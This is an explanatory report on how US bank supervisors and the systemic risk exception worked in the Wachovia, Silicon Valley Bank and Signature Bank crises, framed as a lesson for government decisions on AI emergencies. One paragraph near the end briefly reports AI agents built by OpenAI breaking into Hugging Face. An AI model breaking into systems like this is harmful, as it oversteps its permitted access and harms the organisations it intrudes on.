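# Bank Supervision and Fast Crisis Decisions: What a Government Would Need to Know Before Certifying an AI Emergency

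## How systemic-risk findings are made and how banks are supervised

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of banks by public officials, who may demand information from a bank and use their judgement to decide what to do with it. Regulation is the separate job of writing and enforcing rules. Hsu (2024) compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving in *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as acting head of a US supervisory agency.

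In an emergency, American law also lets the Secretary of the Treasury make a systemic-risk determination about a failed bank, which is a formal finding that resolving the bank in the cheapest way would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Resolving a failed bank means winding it up by paying its depositors what the law allows and selling what it owns. In March 2023 officials took only about two days to reach such findings for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One explanation for the speed is that supervisors had been collecting the facts for years through examinations, reports and stress tests. Whether that is right depends on how a bank fails, what the law then permits, and what supervisors do all year.

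### Why a run kills a bank in days

A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits and keeps only a little in cash. Its borrowers repay over years, while its depositors may ask for their money at any moment. This normally causes no trouble because withdrawals and new deposits roughly cancel out. In a run, many depositors withdraw at once, either because they doubt the bank or because they expect others to doubt it.

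An invented example shows why the second group is behaving sensibly. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 90 million dollars. It has 10 million in cash, plus loans and bonds for which it paid 90 million, so on paper its assets exceed its debts by 10 million. Once withdrawals pass 10 million, it must borrow or start selling. If the loans and bonds would bring only 71 million in a quick sale, the bank has 81 million to cover debts of 90 million. Depositors who leave early still get every dollar. If half the deposits are withdrawn in full, 36 million remains for the other 45 million, or 80 cents on the dollar.

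Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to hurry, but only up to a limit, which was $250,000 in 2023. Uninsured deposits, the money above that limit, often belong to businesses that need it to pay their staff. These depositors have the most to gain from withdrawing first and can move large balances electronically in minutes. A run can also spread to other banks. GAO cites FDIC records showing that on the day Silicon Valley Bank closed, several other banks with large uninsured deposits were already having difficulty meeting withdrawals.

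### The least-cost rule and the way around it

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and takes control of a failed bank as its receiver. In the banking crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let troubled banks stay open, and the losses grew. The FDIC also supported some open banks with money or guarantees. Congress responded in 1991 by adopting the least-cost rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) describes.

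Under the rule, now part of the U.S. Code, the FDIC may spend only what it needs to meet its obligation to insured depositors, and it must choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. It has to compare the alternatives in present value (what future payments are worth today), document its assumptions about interest rates, recoveries on assets and the cost of holding them, and keep that record for at least five years. Tax revenue that the government would forgo counts as a cost. The FDIC also may not protect uninsured depositors or other creditors if doing so would increase the fund's losses.

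Suppose insurance covers half the deposits at the invented bank and nobody has withdrawn yet. The FDIC pays the insured depositors 45 million dollars, takes over their claims on the bank, and recovers half of the 81 million that the assets bring in. It loses 4.5 million, and the uninsured depositors lose the same amount. Paying all depositors in full would cost the FDIC 9 million, so it may not do that.

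Uninsured depositors sometimes lose nothing under the least-cost rule. A buyer may take over their deposits along with the rest of the bank, provided the fund loses no more than it would in a liquidation. The FDIC usually resolves banks by selling some or all of their deposits and assets to an acquirer, because that is often cheapest. But it may not find a willing buyer over a weekend.

The systemic risk exception lifts the rule. The procedure has few steps:

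1. The FDIC's board votes to recommend the exception in writing, by at least two-thirds of its members.
2. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors does the same, also by at least two-thirds.
3. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, determines two things: that keeping to the cheapest method would do serious harm to the economy or to financial stability, and that the proposed action would prevent or soften that harm.

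The FDIC may then protect uninsured depositors. If its fund takes a loss, it must recover the money through a special charge on the banking industry. Most of the accountability comes after the decision. The Secretary must notify the banking committees of both houses of Congress in writing within three days, describing the basis for the finding, and must keep documentation for GAO, which reviews every determination. A July 2026 law, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank. The act took effect without the President's signature (Orrick, 2026, *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president's signature*).

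Congress wrote the systemic-risk exception without a numerical threshold, a list of required evidence or a waiting period. The Congressional Research Service explains that the exception is broad because the danger is unpredictable and moves fast. It also gives the objection that officials may have "itchy trigger fingers" and step in before anyone has proved the need. Another objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. If large depositors expect a rescue, they have less reason to care how their bank behaves.

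Officials have used the exception six times, five of them in the crisis of 2008 and 2009, starting with Wachovia, and once in 2023. None of the first five involved a bank in FDIC receivership, and two of them supported crisis programmes open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress confined the exception to receiverships. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section sets out a parallel procedure for failing financial companies that are not insured banks, which also requires both boards to recommend action, each by two-thirds of the members then serving. A proposal before the House Financial Services Committee (2025), which has not become law, would let the FDIC pass over the cheapest method on a joint determination with the Federal Reserve. They would only have to consult the Treasury Secretary.

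A systemic-risk determination depends on two different sets of facts. The first is the condition of the failing bank, which decides whether there is a receivership at all; in 2023 state officials closed both banks for inadequate liquidity and insolvency. The second is the harm to other banks, employers and markets, which may themselves be in good order. According to GAO, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the exception that weekend on six grounds. They expected withdrawals at other banks, pressure on those banks' cash, scarcer credit, companies unable to make payroll, falling market confidence, and wider economic damage. A detailed examination file on the failed bank helps a little, because it shows who the depositors are and which other banks resemble it, but most of the finding depends on information about other banks, companies and markets.

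### Who supervises banks, and with what

Several agencies divide bank supervision according to each bank's charter, or licence to operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Hsu's agency, supervises banks with national charters. States charter the rest and supervise them jointly with a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC for those that have not. California and the Federal Reserve therefore supervised Silicon Valley Bank, while New York and the FDIC supervised Signature Bank. The Federal Reserve also oversees the holding companies that own banks. *The Federal Reserve's role in bank supervision* (Bernanke, 2010), by its chairman at the time, put its share at about 5,000 holding companies and 850 state banks.

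Examiners review a bank's loans, records and controls and question its managers. According to Hsu, it takes more than five years to qualify as a national bank examiner, and the OCC's examiners in charge of large banks average 29 years at the agency. The largest banks have resident examiners assigned to them full time. Teams visit smaller banks periodically, and the July 2026 act will make those visits rarer for some banks because it raised the asset ceiling for an 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion (Orrick, 2026). Hsu concedes that the 2008 crisis exposed the limits of relying on a single on-site team at a global bank. Agencies now give more weight to specialist teams that compare one kind of risk, such as liquidity, across a group of banks.

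Supervisors receive regular reports from banks even when no examiner is on site. Every insured bank files a Call Report, a statement of its condition, each quarter. Large banking companies also send the Federal Reserve a detailed liquidity report, the FR 2052a, daily or monthly depending on the firm.

Supervisors summarize their judgement of a bank in a CAMELS rating, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The score ranges from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It is confidential, which makes sense because news of a poor rating could start a run.

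A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose, and how much capital it would have left, in a hypothetical severe downturn. The Federal Reserve led the best-known early one in 2009. Its staff estimated large banks' loan losses and revenues in a worse economy, then used those estimates to work out how much capital each bank would need to absorb the losses and keep lending.

### The claim that supervision makes speed possible

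The fullest official statement of the claim dates from January 2010, when Congress was rewriting financial law and senators had asked why the Federal Reserve should keep supervising banks. Bernanke (2010) replied in *The Public Policy Case for a Role for the Federal Reserve* that the Federal Reserve's ability to deal with threats to financial stability "depends critically on the information, expertise, and powers" it has as both supervisor and central bank. He added that it could not reliably get the same knowledge from other supervisors' reports.

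He gave three examples. After the stock market crash of October 1987, banks began to pull back from lending to securities firms, which needed credit to settle their trades. Examiners inside the major banks assessed funding pressures and possible losses. Senior officials used those findings to urge bank managers to borrow from the Federal Reserve and lend to creditworthy firms, and the banks did. In February 1990 the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed, and its solvent subsidiaries could not easily sell their holdings. The Federal Reserve knew the banks that settled the subsidiaries' trades because it supervised them, and it worked through them to wind the firm down in an orderly way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Reserve sent examiners to the back-up site of a large damaged bank, where they sorted out conflicting accounts of the bank's condition.

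Bernanke was defending his own institution's powers and chose the examples himself. None of them was a systemic-risk determination. The events of 1987 and 1990 came before the 1991 law, and the 2001 emergency did not begin with a bank's failure. They still show that "supervision" can mean several kinds of help in a crisis.

Standing information is what the government already holds when the crisis begins: the last Call Report, the current rating, and the latest stress test. It is available immediately, but it goes out of date. The Call Reports that Treasury staff consulted in March 2023 described balance sheets as of December 31, ten weeks earlier.

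Standing access means that officials already have the people, channels and legal rights to get new facts from a firm within hours. The 2001 case is an almost pure example, because no file compiled before the attacks could have described the damage.

Supervision may also give officials enough knowledge of a firm to interpret new facts. Suppose a bank reports that withdrawals have doubled since morning. An official who doesn't know how much customers usually withdraw on a Friday, or whether one big customer was already due to move its money, would struggle to interpret the increase. In the Drexel case, knowing how payments and settlement worked seems to have mattered at least as much as any document.

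On-demand readiness requires a firm to keep certain records in a form it can hand over within a set time, without sending them routinely. A government could impose this duty even if it had no examiners. A bank might, for instance, have to maintain a current list of its uninsured depositors and produce it within a day. That would save hours in a crisis, provided somebody had the right to ask for the list and knew how to read it.

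The six uses of the exception cannot settle the claim by themselves, because the exception exists for insured banks and every insured bank has a supervisor, so the six cases include no unsupervised bank to compare. The comparison has to come from firms outside full bank supervision. Bernanke named several that had escaped it before 2008, including the insurer American International Group. If officials judged the danger from such a firm just as quickly and as well as they did for banks, then supervision does not explain the speed and quality of their decisions about banks.

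It would also count against the claim if the facts that moved the deciders came mostly from share prices, newspapers and telephone calls from alarmed investors. If those facts came from supervised banks but only during the weekend itself, then access mattered more than the years of stored data. The law alone might also explain the speed, because a broad standard applied by two small boards and one cabinet officer lets people decide quickly on thin evidence. The outcome of 2023 cannot rule this out. GAO thinks the intervention probably helped prevent further instability, but the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme at the same time, and nobody can observe what would have happened without either.

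In an earlier review, from April 2023, GAO concluded that regulators had not escalated their actions in time at the two banks, although the FDIC had been finding weaknesses in Signature's liquidity management since 2018. That is a serious criticism of supervision as a way to prevent bank failures, but it weakens the claim that supervision helps officials decide quickly in a crisis only if the people deciding that weekend made no use of what examiners knew. Hsu complains, with some justice, that the public notices supervision only when it goes wrong. However, no bank failure could refute an argument based on unseen successes.

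People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because officials have begun to treat some AI models as possible sources of sudden and wide harm. In April 2026 the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs over Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had held back from public release. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* reports that some of its sources took the Federal Reserve chair's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a government agency able to block or pull dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and the company's own policy proposals (Anthropic, 2026) include continuing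 disclosure of risks and incidents. By early October the United States had a voluntary document, signed at the White House by executives of six companies, who pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) interpreted the document as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now. The companies still have considerable control over what outsiders may see and what reaches the public, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

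## Wachovia, September 2008

Officials first used the systemic risk exception over the last weekend of September 2008, for Wachovia. It was the fourth-largest banking company in the United States, with about $812 billion in assets. The OCC supervised its main bank, the Federal Reserve supervised the holding company, and the FDIC, as insurer, kept one examiner on site. On Friday morning the OCC still thought the bank could manage. By the time markets opened on Monday, the government had agreed to help another bank buy Wachovia. Because the agencies had supervised Wachovia for years, the case tests whether long supervision makes fast decisions possible.

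### A weak bank and a refused request

Wachovia's main trouble was mortgages. In 2006 it bought Golden West, a California lender specialising in payment-option mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the difference to their debt. When house prices fell, these loans went bad. Wachovia lost about $9 billion in the second quarter of 2008, and it also held mortgage securities and commercial property loans that it could no longer sell.

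In March 2008, the FDIC lowered its internal rating of Wachovia to a grade meaning that the bank would probably slip to a CAMELS 3 within a year, according to *Systemically Important Institutions and the Issue of "Too Big to Fail"* (Corston, 2010), testimony by the FDIC official who oversaw the agency's work on large banks. The Federal Reserve gave the holding company a score of 3 in July, but its examiners still saw only a "remote" threat to the company's survival. Phil Angelides, who chaired the official inquiry into the crisis, cited that judgement at a hearing recorded in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Too Big to Fail* (2010). The OCC cut the bank to a 3 in August.

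On September 11 Wachovia asked the Federal Reserve for relief from a rule that limits how much an insured bank may lend to other parts of its own company. The holding company wanted to use the banks' money to meet its needs. Federal Reserve officials refused because they believed Wachovia had a strong cash position, according to the FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in the agency's history of the period. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, and the government rescued the insurer AIG the same week. Wachovia's customers withdrew about $8.3 billion that week, mostly from large commercial accounts. The Federal Reserve granted the request on September 19.

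The refusal does not prove that the Federal Reserve had bad information, since Wachovia's cash may well have been strong on September 11. But the judgement about cash went out of date in about a week, and a shortage of cash brought the bank down. Supervisors took even longer to update the ratings, which they did not cut again until Sunday, September 28, when they were already negotiating with buyers.

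### From Thursday evening to Monday morning

On Thursday, September 25, Wachovia tested how easily it could borrow overnight. Most of the firms it approached lent to it, but two regular lenders refused. The OCC did not consider the refusals catastrophic, because Wachovia normally lent more overnight than it borrowed. Late that evening regulators closed Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings bank and another big holder of payment-option mortgages. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase at no cost to the insurance fund. Washington Mutual's bondholders and other unsecured creditors took the losses, and Wachovia's lenders could easily imagine the same happening to them.

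On Friday morning the OCC told the FDIC that Wachovia's liquidity remained manageable. Then the share price plunged, the cost of insuring Wachovia's debt against default jumped, and many trading partners demanded collateral. Depositors took out about $5.7 billion. Wachovia could not renew $1.1 billion of short-term borrowing, and it had to find another $3.2 billion to meet backup funding commitments on certain notes. These outflows totalled about $10 billion in one day. By evening its managers had told the OCC that, without a rescue, they could not pay the claims falling due on Monday morning. They named Citigroup and Wells Fargo as possible buyers.

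Citigroup wanted government help from the start. Wells Fargo was considering buying Wachovia without it, but on Sunday morning it withdrew that offer and asked for help too. Either deal now required the exception, because FDIC assistance would benefit Wachovia's shareholders.

The two bids divided future losses on Wachovia's loans differently. Wells Fargo would have taken the first $2 billion of losses on a pool of up to $127.3 billion and shared the rest with the FDIC, which would have paid 80 percent, up to $20 billion. FDIC staff estimated that this would cost the insurance fund $5.6 billion to $7.2 billion. Citigroup offered to take the first $42 billion of losses on a $312 billion pool, with the FDIC covering the rest, and to give the FDIC $12 billion in preferred stock and warrants. Staff expected the pool to lose between $35 billion and $52 billion. At the top of that range, the FDIC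 would pay $10 billion and hold securities worth $12 billion, so staff projected no loss and chose Citigroup.

That estimate is probably the weekend's best example of how examiners' knowledge helped. FDIC field staff produced it with the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and it is hard to see how anyone starting on Friday night could have valued $312 billion of loans without people who already knew them. Corston warned, though, that the projections were uncertain because there had been so little time.

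Officials decided to invoke the exception before they had finished the paperwork. At nine on Monday morning, Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's general counsel, told the Federal Open Market Committee (2008), which sets US interest rates, that the government had invoked it late on Sunday afternoon. The Federal Reserve Board had voted on Sunday, but the FDIC's board voted only on Monday, before markets opened, using a staff memorandum dated that day. The memorandum is the best guide to what officials knew, but it partly records a case that senior people had already accepted.

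### Where the numbers in the liquidity table came from

The first half of the memorandum concerned Wachovia itself and centred on a table of its liquidity. FDIC staff counted $103.1 billion of cash and borrowing capacity and projected outflows of $115.5 billion, which left a gap of $12.4 billion.

| Part of the calculation | Amount | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing capacity at the Federal Reserve | about $52 billion | Collateral already pledged there, less loans outstanding |
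| Cash and other sources | about $51 billion | The OCC's continuous examination of the bank |
| Total available | $103.1 billion | |
| Projected outflows | $115.5 billion | June figures for uninsured deposits, and a run-off rate taken from other banks under stress |
| Shortfall | $12.4 billion | |

The Federal Reserve figure is the most reliable. Banks can borrow from the Federal Reserve through its discount window if they pledge assets as security, and many pledge them in advance. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, told his colleagues on the Monday call that Wachovia had pledged enough collateral to borrow a little over $64 billion. It had already borrowed $12.5 billion, which left about $52 billion. The Federal Reserve knew this number because it was the lender and bore the risk if the collateral was valued wrongly. It did not need an examiner to find it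 out, so a central bank with no supervisory powers could have known it too.

The remaining $51 billion or so owes more to supervision. The FDIC did not supervise Wachovia's main bank and got the bank's internal reports from or through the OCC. OCC examiners worked at the bank continuously, so they could find out what it held that weekend instead of relying on information they had already collected. A Call Report would have been too out of date to help, because Wachovia had lost $10 billion of funding on Friday alone.

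The information about uninsured deposits was weaker. The figures were from the end of June, thirteen weeks before the memorandum. Lacker put the amount at $150 billion. Large commercial accounts, which are mostly uninsured, had been leaving since Lehman's bankruptcy, so some of the money in the June figures had probably already gone. If so, staff slightly overstated how much could still be withdrawn.

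They then assumed that 1.5 percent would leave each day, a rate they took from other banks under stress. Nobody could have found it in Wachovia's files. Friday's experience made it look reasonable, since the FDIC later calculated that day's outflow at 1.4 percent of domestic deposits. However, Lacker told the committee that Wachovia had lost an average of only about $1 billion a day over the previous couple of weeks. Losing 1.5 percent of its $422 billion of domestic deposits would mean about $6.3 billion a day, or six times as much.

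So the table's result depended on whether Friday was the start of a run or its worst day. Projected outflows about 11 percent lower would have closed the gap. Lacker thought that in a calm week Wachovia's liquidity would last until Thursday or Friday. Corston told the inquiry that the FDIC did not know whether the bank would have enough to operate on Monday. Both men could be right, because Corston had to plan for a run. GAO reported in its April 2010 review of the first uses of the exception that projected outflows from deposits and retail brokerage accounts weighed most heavily in the FDIC's conclusion.

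The staff's assumption was still defensible. After Washington Mutual failed, a calm week was not very likely, and if staff had been too optimistic, Wachovia could have failed in a disorderly way with no buyer. But examiners could tell the board only roughly how much money Wachovia had, not how fast frightened customers would withdraw theirs. To estimate that, staff relied on what had happened elsewhere and on the warning from Wachovia's own managers.

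### The harm to everybody else

The exception also required a finding about the wider economy. According to GAO, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve projected that closing Wachovia in the cheapest way would cost the insurance fund nothing. The losses would have fallen on Wachovia's creditors, such as holders of its subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind other claims), perhaps its senior bondholders, and depositors at its foreign offices. Officials wanted to spare these creditors because they feared how other creditors would react to their losses.

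They thought the damage from a failure could spread in several ways. Money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts, held Wachovia's short-term debt. One prominent fund had fallen below its usual value of a dollar a share on September 16 because of its Lehman holdings, and assets in funds of this type had shrunk by roughly $350 billion in two weeks. Further losses could speed up the withdrawals. Wachovia also met every official definition of a well-capitalised bank, so its failure would give investors a reason to doubt other banks that met them. Several large American banks relied partly on foreign deposits, and those depositors might leave if Wachovia's foreign depositors lost money. Banks short of funds would then lend less to households and companies. FDIC staff wrote in the memorandum that short-term funding markets might "virtually cease".

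This account is plausible, and Lehman's failure had just demonstrated it. But most of the evidence for it was public, such as share prices, the cost of insuring debt, and the shrinking of the money funds. The rest was judgement about how investors would react, along with some information from inside government. The Federal Reserve listed the financial firms with the largest exposures to Wachovia, prominently including mutual funds, and noted that Wachovia took part in all the main payment and settlement systems. From this, officials could tell where losses might fall, but not what would happen next.

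According to the FDIC's history, officials also wanted to know more about which debtholders would benefit from a rescue and how much effect any help might have, but they could not find out in time. The holders' identity matters because a long-term investor can absorb a loss on a bond and do nothing, while a money market fund that takes the same loss may face withdrawals the next morning.

Corston presented the staff's case to the FDIC's board. He testified that staff had information about Wachovia but very little about the effect on others. They knew this effect would weigh heavily in the decision, but it was "very difficult to provide hard facts" about it. The vote was unanimous, but Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chair, told the meeting that she was "not completely comfortable" with the decision and did not know whether it was the best resolution.

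The FDIC had reason to expect this problem, because its 2007 and 2008 rehearsals of a large bank's failure had shown that it lacked information about holding companies, their affiliates, and their connections to other financial firms. Afterwards it adopted rules requiring banks to have information ready on demand. One required large banks to be able to produce depositor data in a standard format if they failed. Another, in December 2008, specified which records troubled banks must keep on derivatives and similar contracts, because the FDIC has only one business day after a failure to decide what to do with the contracts. These rules would have saved time over a weekend like Wachovia's, but the information they required would not have shown how lenders to other banks would behave.

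### "At any time prior to the 27th of September"

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission took up this weakness at its 2010 hearing. Angelides had Wachovia's examination reports from April 2007, July 2008 and August 2008, and found no assessment in them of how the bank's failure would affect the financial system. The earliest he found was in documents from the weekend itself, after the run had begun. He asked Alvarez and Corston whether anyone had studied this before September 27.

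Neither Alvarez nor Corston named an earlier assessment of Wachovia's systemic importance. Alvarez said the law required examiners to focus on the safety of each institution, gave no banking regulator the job of studying the whole financial system, and made the Federal Reserve defer to a bank's primary regulator. Corston pointed to an FDIC committee on national risks, which had worried about liquidity and complex securities and had asked the agency's examiner at Wachovia to gather information on them. He admitted that the FDIC had not realized how quickly lenders would pull back. Both called the omission a gap in the law, which Congress had since tried to close.

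Alvarez's answer explains the examination reports better than it explains the Federal Reserve's conduct. GAO's 2010 review lists containing systemic risk as a Federal Reserve responsibility separate from bank supervision. The Federal Reserve did not need an examiner's permission to study what would happen if the fourth-largest bank failed. This case counts against Bernanke's argument that combining the two roles gives the Federal Reserve a special understanding of threats to stability, because it had both roles and its written analysis of the threat seems to have begun on the Saturday.

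The hearing also produced some of the most direct testimony in favour of supervision. Angelides complained that the Federal Reserve had written no legal opinion and no valuation of collateral during the Lehman weekend, yet wrote extensive memoranda on Wachovia two weeks later. Alvarez answered that the Federal Reserve had supervised Wachovia but not Lehman, so it had better access to information about Wachovia and understood the company better. He was defending his employer, and the two cases differed in other ways, most importantly that Lehman was not an insured bank, so the exception could not apply to it. Still, his explanation fits the liquidity table. Officials could describe Wachovia's cash, collateral and loans within two days because people in government were already dealing with them.

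Corston thought the FDIC had less information about Wachovia than about Washington Mutual. He testified that the FDIC "wasn't informed until the weekend", but his own written statement describes senior FDIC staff meeting on September 23 to discuss Wachovia's liquidity, so he presumably meant that nobody had told them failure was close. The FDIC had time to plan for Washington Mutual, which was a much simpler bank, with no foreign deposits and no large securities business. Washington Mutual had also been trying to sell itself since early 2008, so several possible buyers had already studied its books. Part of the readiness there came from the sale process and had little to do with examiners.

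### A buyer without FDIC help

The Citigroup deal never took effect. On Tuesday, September 30, the Internal Revenue Service made it much easier for a buyer to use an acquired bank's losses to reduce its own taxes. On Thursday Wells Fargo came back with an offer for the whole company, worth about $7 a share compared with Citigroup's $1, and this time it wanted no FDIC assistance. Wachovia's board accepted that night, and the FDIC paid nothing under the exception.

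A private buyer turned up four days later, which could suggest that the officials had been wrong on Sunday. Bill Thomas, the inquiry's vice-chairman, objected that the rescue still had a public cost, because the tax change gave up government revenue. Angelides recalled an estimate of about $7 billion. The Treasury's inspector general later found no basis for the charge that officials had timed the tax notice to help a particular deal, but Corston connected the notice to the improved bid. Wells Fargo also had four more days to study Wachovia, which stayed open during that time under a public promise that all its depositors were safe.

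Treasury and FDIC officials told GAO that one measure of success was Wachovia's ability to open on Monday and meet its obligations. They conceded that it was difficult to separate the effect of the announcement from that of other events at the time. GAO concluded that, because Wachovia did not fail, nobody knows how much harm its failure would have done.

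## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, March 2023

On Sunday, March 12, 2023, officials invoked the systemic risk exception for both Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank. The runs were far faster than Wachovia's. SVB's customers asked to withdraw almost a quarter of their deposits on Thursday, March 9, while Wachovia lost about 1.4 percent of its domestic deposits on its worst day. The evidence about what officials knew is also better than for Wachovia, because GAO reviewed the emails, meeting records and work papers that agency staff produced that weekend.

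### Two runs in two days

SVB served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its assets grew from $56 billion in 2018 to $209 billion in 2022, and it bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 it had more than $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, equal to 89 percent of its highest-quality capital. On Wednesday, March 8, it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and hoped to raise about $2.25 billion from investors. Silvergate, a bank with many cryptocurrency customers, announced the same day that it would shut down.

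GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) describes what happened next. On Thursday SVB's customers asked to withdraw more than $40 billion. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco worked with the bank to arrange collateral for a discount window loan. That evening the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC that SVB might fail, and the heads of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve began talking informally about whether a failure would endanger the financial system.

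By Friday morning SVB expected requests for another $100 billion. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that came to about four-fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. SVB did not have enough collateral to borrow that much. It was still arranging collateral during the run, whereas Wachovia had pledged enough in advance to borrow over $64 billion.

California closed SVB at 11:15 a.m. and the FDIC became receiver. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a new bank and said it intended to pay uninsured depositors part of their money as early as Monday. Some companies could not wait because they had to pay their staff, and they sold their claims that day for 90 cents on the dollar. The buyers presumably expected to recover more than that, so the companies gave up money to get cash sooner. The closure also delayed pay at companies that had no account at SVB, because several payroll firms processed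 wages through it.

Depositors withdrew $18.6 billion from Signature, a New York bank with about $89 billion in deposits, in a few hours on Friday. In her Senate testimony, *Statement of Adrienne A. Harris* (2023), the head of the New York State Department of Financial Services said this was 20 percent of the bank's deposits and ten times a normal day's withdrawals. Late that afternoon, the Federal Reserve told the FDIC that Signature had overdrawn its account.

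Signature had no arrangement for pledging its available collateral directly to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so officials had to improvise one that night. The Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender that held $6.5 billion of Signature's assets as security, agreed to let the New York Reserve Bank's claim on them rank ahead of its own. The Reserve Bank then lent Signature $5.6 billion. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire, its system for large payments, open until 11:30 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. so that Signature could send 692 payments worth about $14 billion. About 1,000 more, worth $4.6 billion, had to wait until Monday.

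### Signature's changing figures

Signature had survived Friday, and its regulators had two days to judge whether it could open on Monday. On Saturday afternoon its executives would not commit to a time for producing data, so the regulators set a deadline of 4:00 p.m. The first figures arrived at 4:44 and were incomplete. The numbers then kept changing:

- **Payments waiting to go out.** New York estimated $4.6 billion on Friday night. Signature put it at $3 billion on Saturday at noon and between $1.6 billion and $2.3 billion that evening. By Sunday evening the estimate was between $7.4 billion and $7.9 billion.
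- **Securities available as collateral.** Executives insisted that they had more than $5 billion. On a call at 10:00 p.m. on Saturday they cut this to $900 million and gave no explanation.
- **Loans available as collateral.** Signature counted on $18 billion of loans to investment funds. The New York Reserve Bank had already refused to accept them because foreign investors were involved.
- **New deposits.** Signature expected $6 billion, including $5 billion from one virtual currency company.

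New York also happened to regulate the virtual currency company. The company told the department that it was moving about half the amount Signature had claimed, and that the money could not arrive before Tuesday.

Examiners also had reason to doubt Signature's figures for securities. A bond that already secures one loan cannot secure another, so a bank that under-reports its pledged bonds appears able to borrow more than it can. According to the FDIC's review, quoted in bankregblog's *The NYSDFS Report on the Failure of Signature Bank*, examiners questioned Signature's figure for pledged securities in February 2023. The bank had to refile its Call Report for the end of 2022, raising the figure by several billion dollars. It kept making the same mistake in the liquidity reports it gave examiners until the day it failed.

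On Sunday the regulators could count on only $4.27 billion being available on Monday morning, which would not cover even the payments already waiting. They also thought the bank had to be ready to lose at least another 20 percent of its remaining deposits, or roughly $11 billion, the same share it had lost on Friday. As with Wachovia, regulators based their forecast of the run on recent bad experience.

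This episode is the strongest evidence for the value of supervision in the March 2023 case. Signature projected that it would have plenty of money, and an official who knew nothing else about the bank might have let it open. Some of the doubts came from the New York Reserve Bank, which knew, as a lender, what collateral it would accept. But examiners brought the Call Report error to light, and the virtual currency company answered questions from a department that already supervised it.

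### Sunday, March 12

On Saturday, Federal Reserve and FDIC staff began working together on a recommendation, and Federal Reserve staff started drafting a memorandum. The final steps took less than eight hours.

| Time on Sunday | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen tells CBS News that the Treasury is not considering a bailout of the banks' owners and investors |
| 12:00 to 3:09 p.m. | Signature gives its regulators four different liquidity projections |
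| 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board meets to approve the recommendation |
| 3:30 p.m. | The deadline for bids for SVB passes |
| 5:00 to 5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves its recommendation |
| About 5:30 p.m. | New York closes Signature and appoints the FDIC as receiver |
| 5:56 p.m. | Yellen approves the determinations for both banks |
| 6:15 p.m. | The agencies announce that they will protect all depositors at both banks, and the Federal Reserve announces a new lending programme |

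The Federal Reserve Board therefore acted two hours before bids for SVB were due. The FDIC received one valid bid, and two other bidders made offers without their own boards' approval. None of the offers passed the least-cost test. They covered only the insured deposits because that was all the FDIC had put up for sale. After the determination, the FDIC restarted the sale so that buyers could bid for everything.

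One could criticize this order of events, since nobody had yet asked buyers what they would pay for the whole bank, including its uninsured deposits. But waiting would have been risky because Asian markets would open that evening, and the FDIC had started marketing SVB only at 8:15 p.m. on Saturday. Federal Reserve staff considered partly protecting uninsured depositors. They thought this would help somewhat, but that large losses for those depositors would still do significant damage in financial markets.

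FDIC staff had little ready-made material for the sale. Large banks must give the FDIC a plan for their failure. SVB had filed its first one in December 2022, using information from the end of 2021, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. Staff had provisionally judged that it was not thorough, partly because it did not list possible buyers. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023. The FDIC drew up a list of 24 potential bidders on the Friday SVB closed.

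### What officials relied on

Signature's own cash shortage justified closing it, but the finding of wider harm depended on what was happening at other banks. The six grounds for the exception drew on different sources:

| Expected harm | What came through supervision | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals at other banks | Live deposit figures from the largest global banks and regional banks, and the kinds of customers leaving some of them | Press releases and research on earlier panics |
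| Pressure on banks' cash | Examiners' updated figures on securities, liquid assets and uninsured deposits | Discount window borrowing, which the Federal Reserve knew as the lender |
| Scarcer credit | Monitoring of how certain banks were replacing lost deposits | Experience of earlier crises |
| Companies unable to pay staff | Which companies were withdrawing large sums from regional banks | Reports from companies and the news |
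| Falling confidence | Little direct evidence | Bank share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt |
| Wider economic damage | Little direct evidence | Economic theory and earlier episodes |

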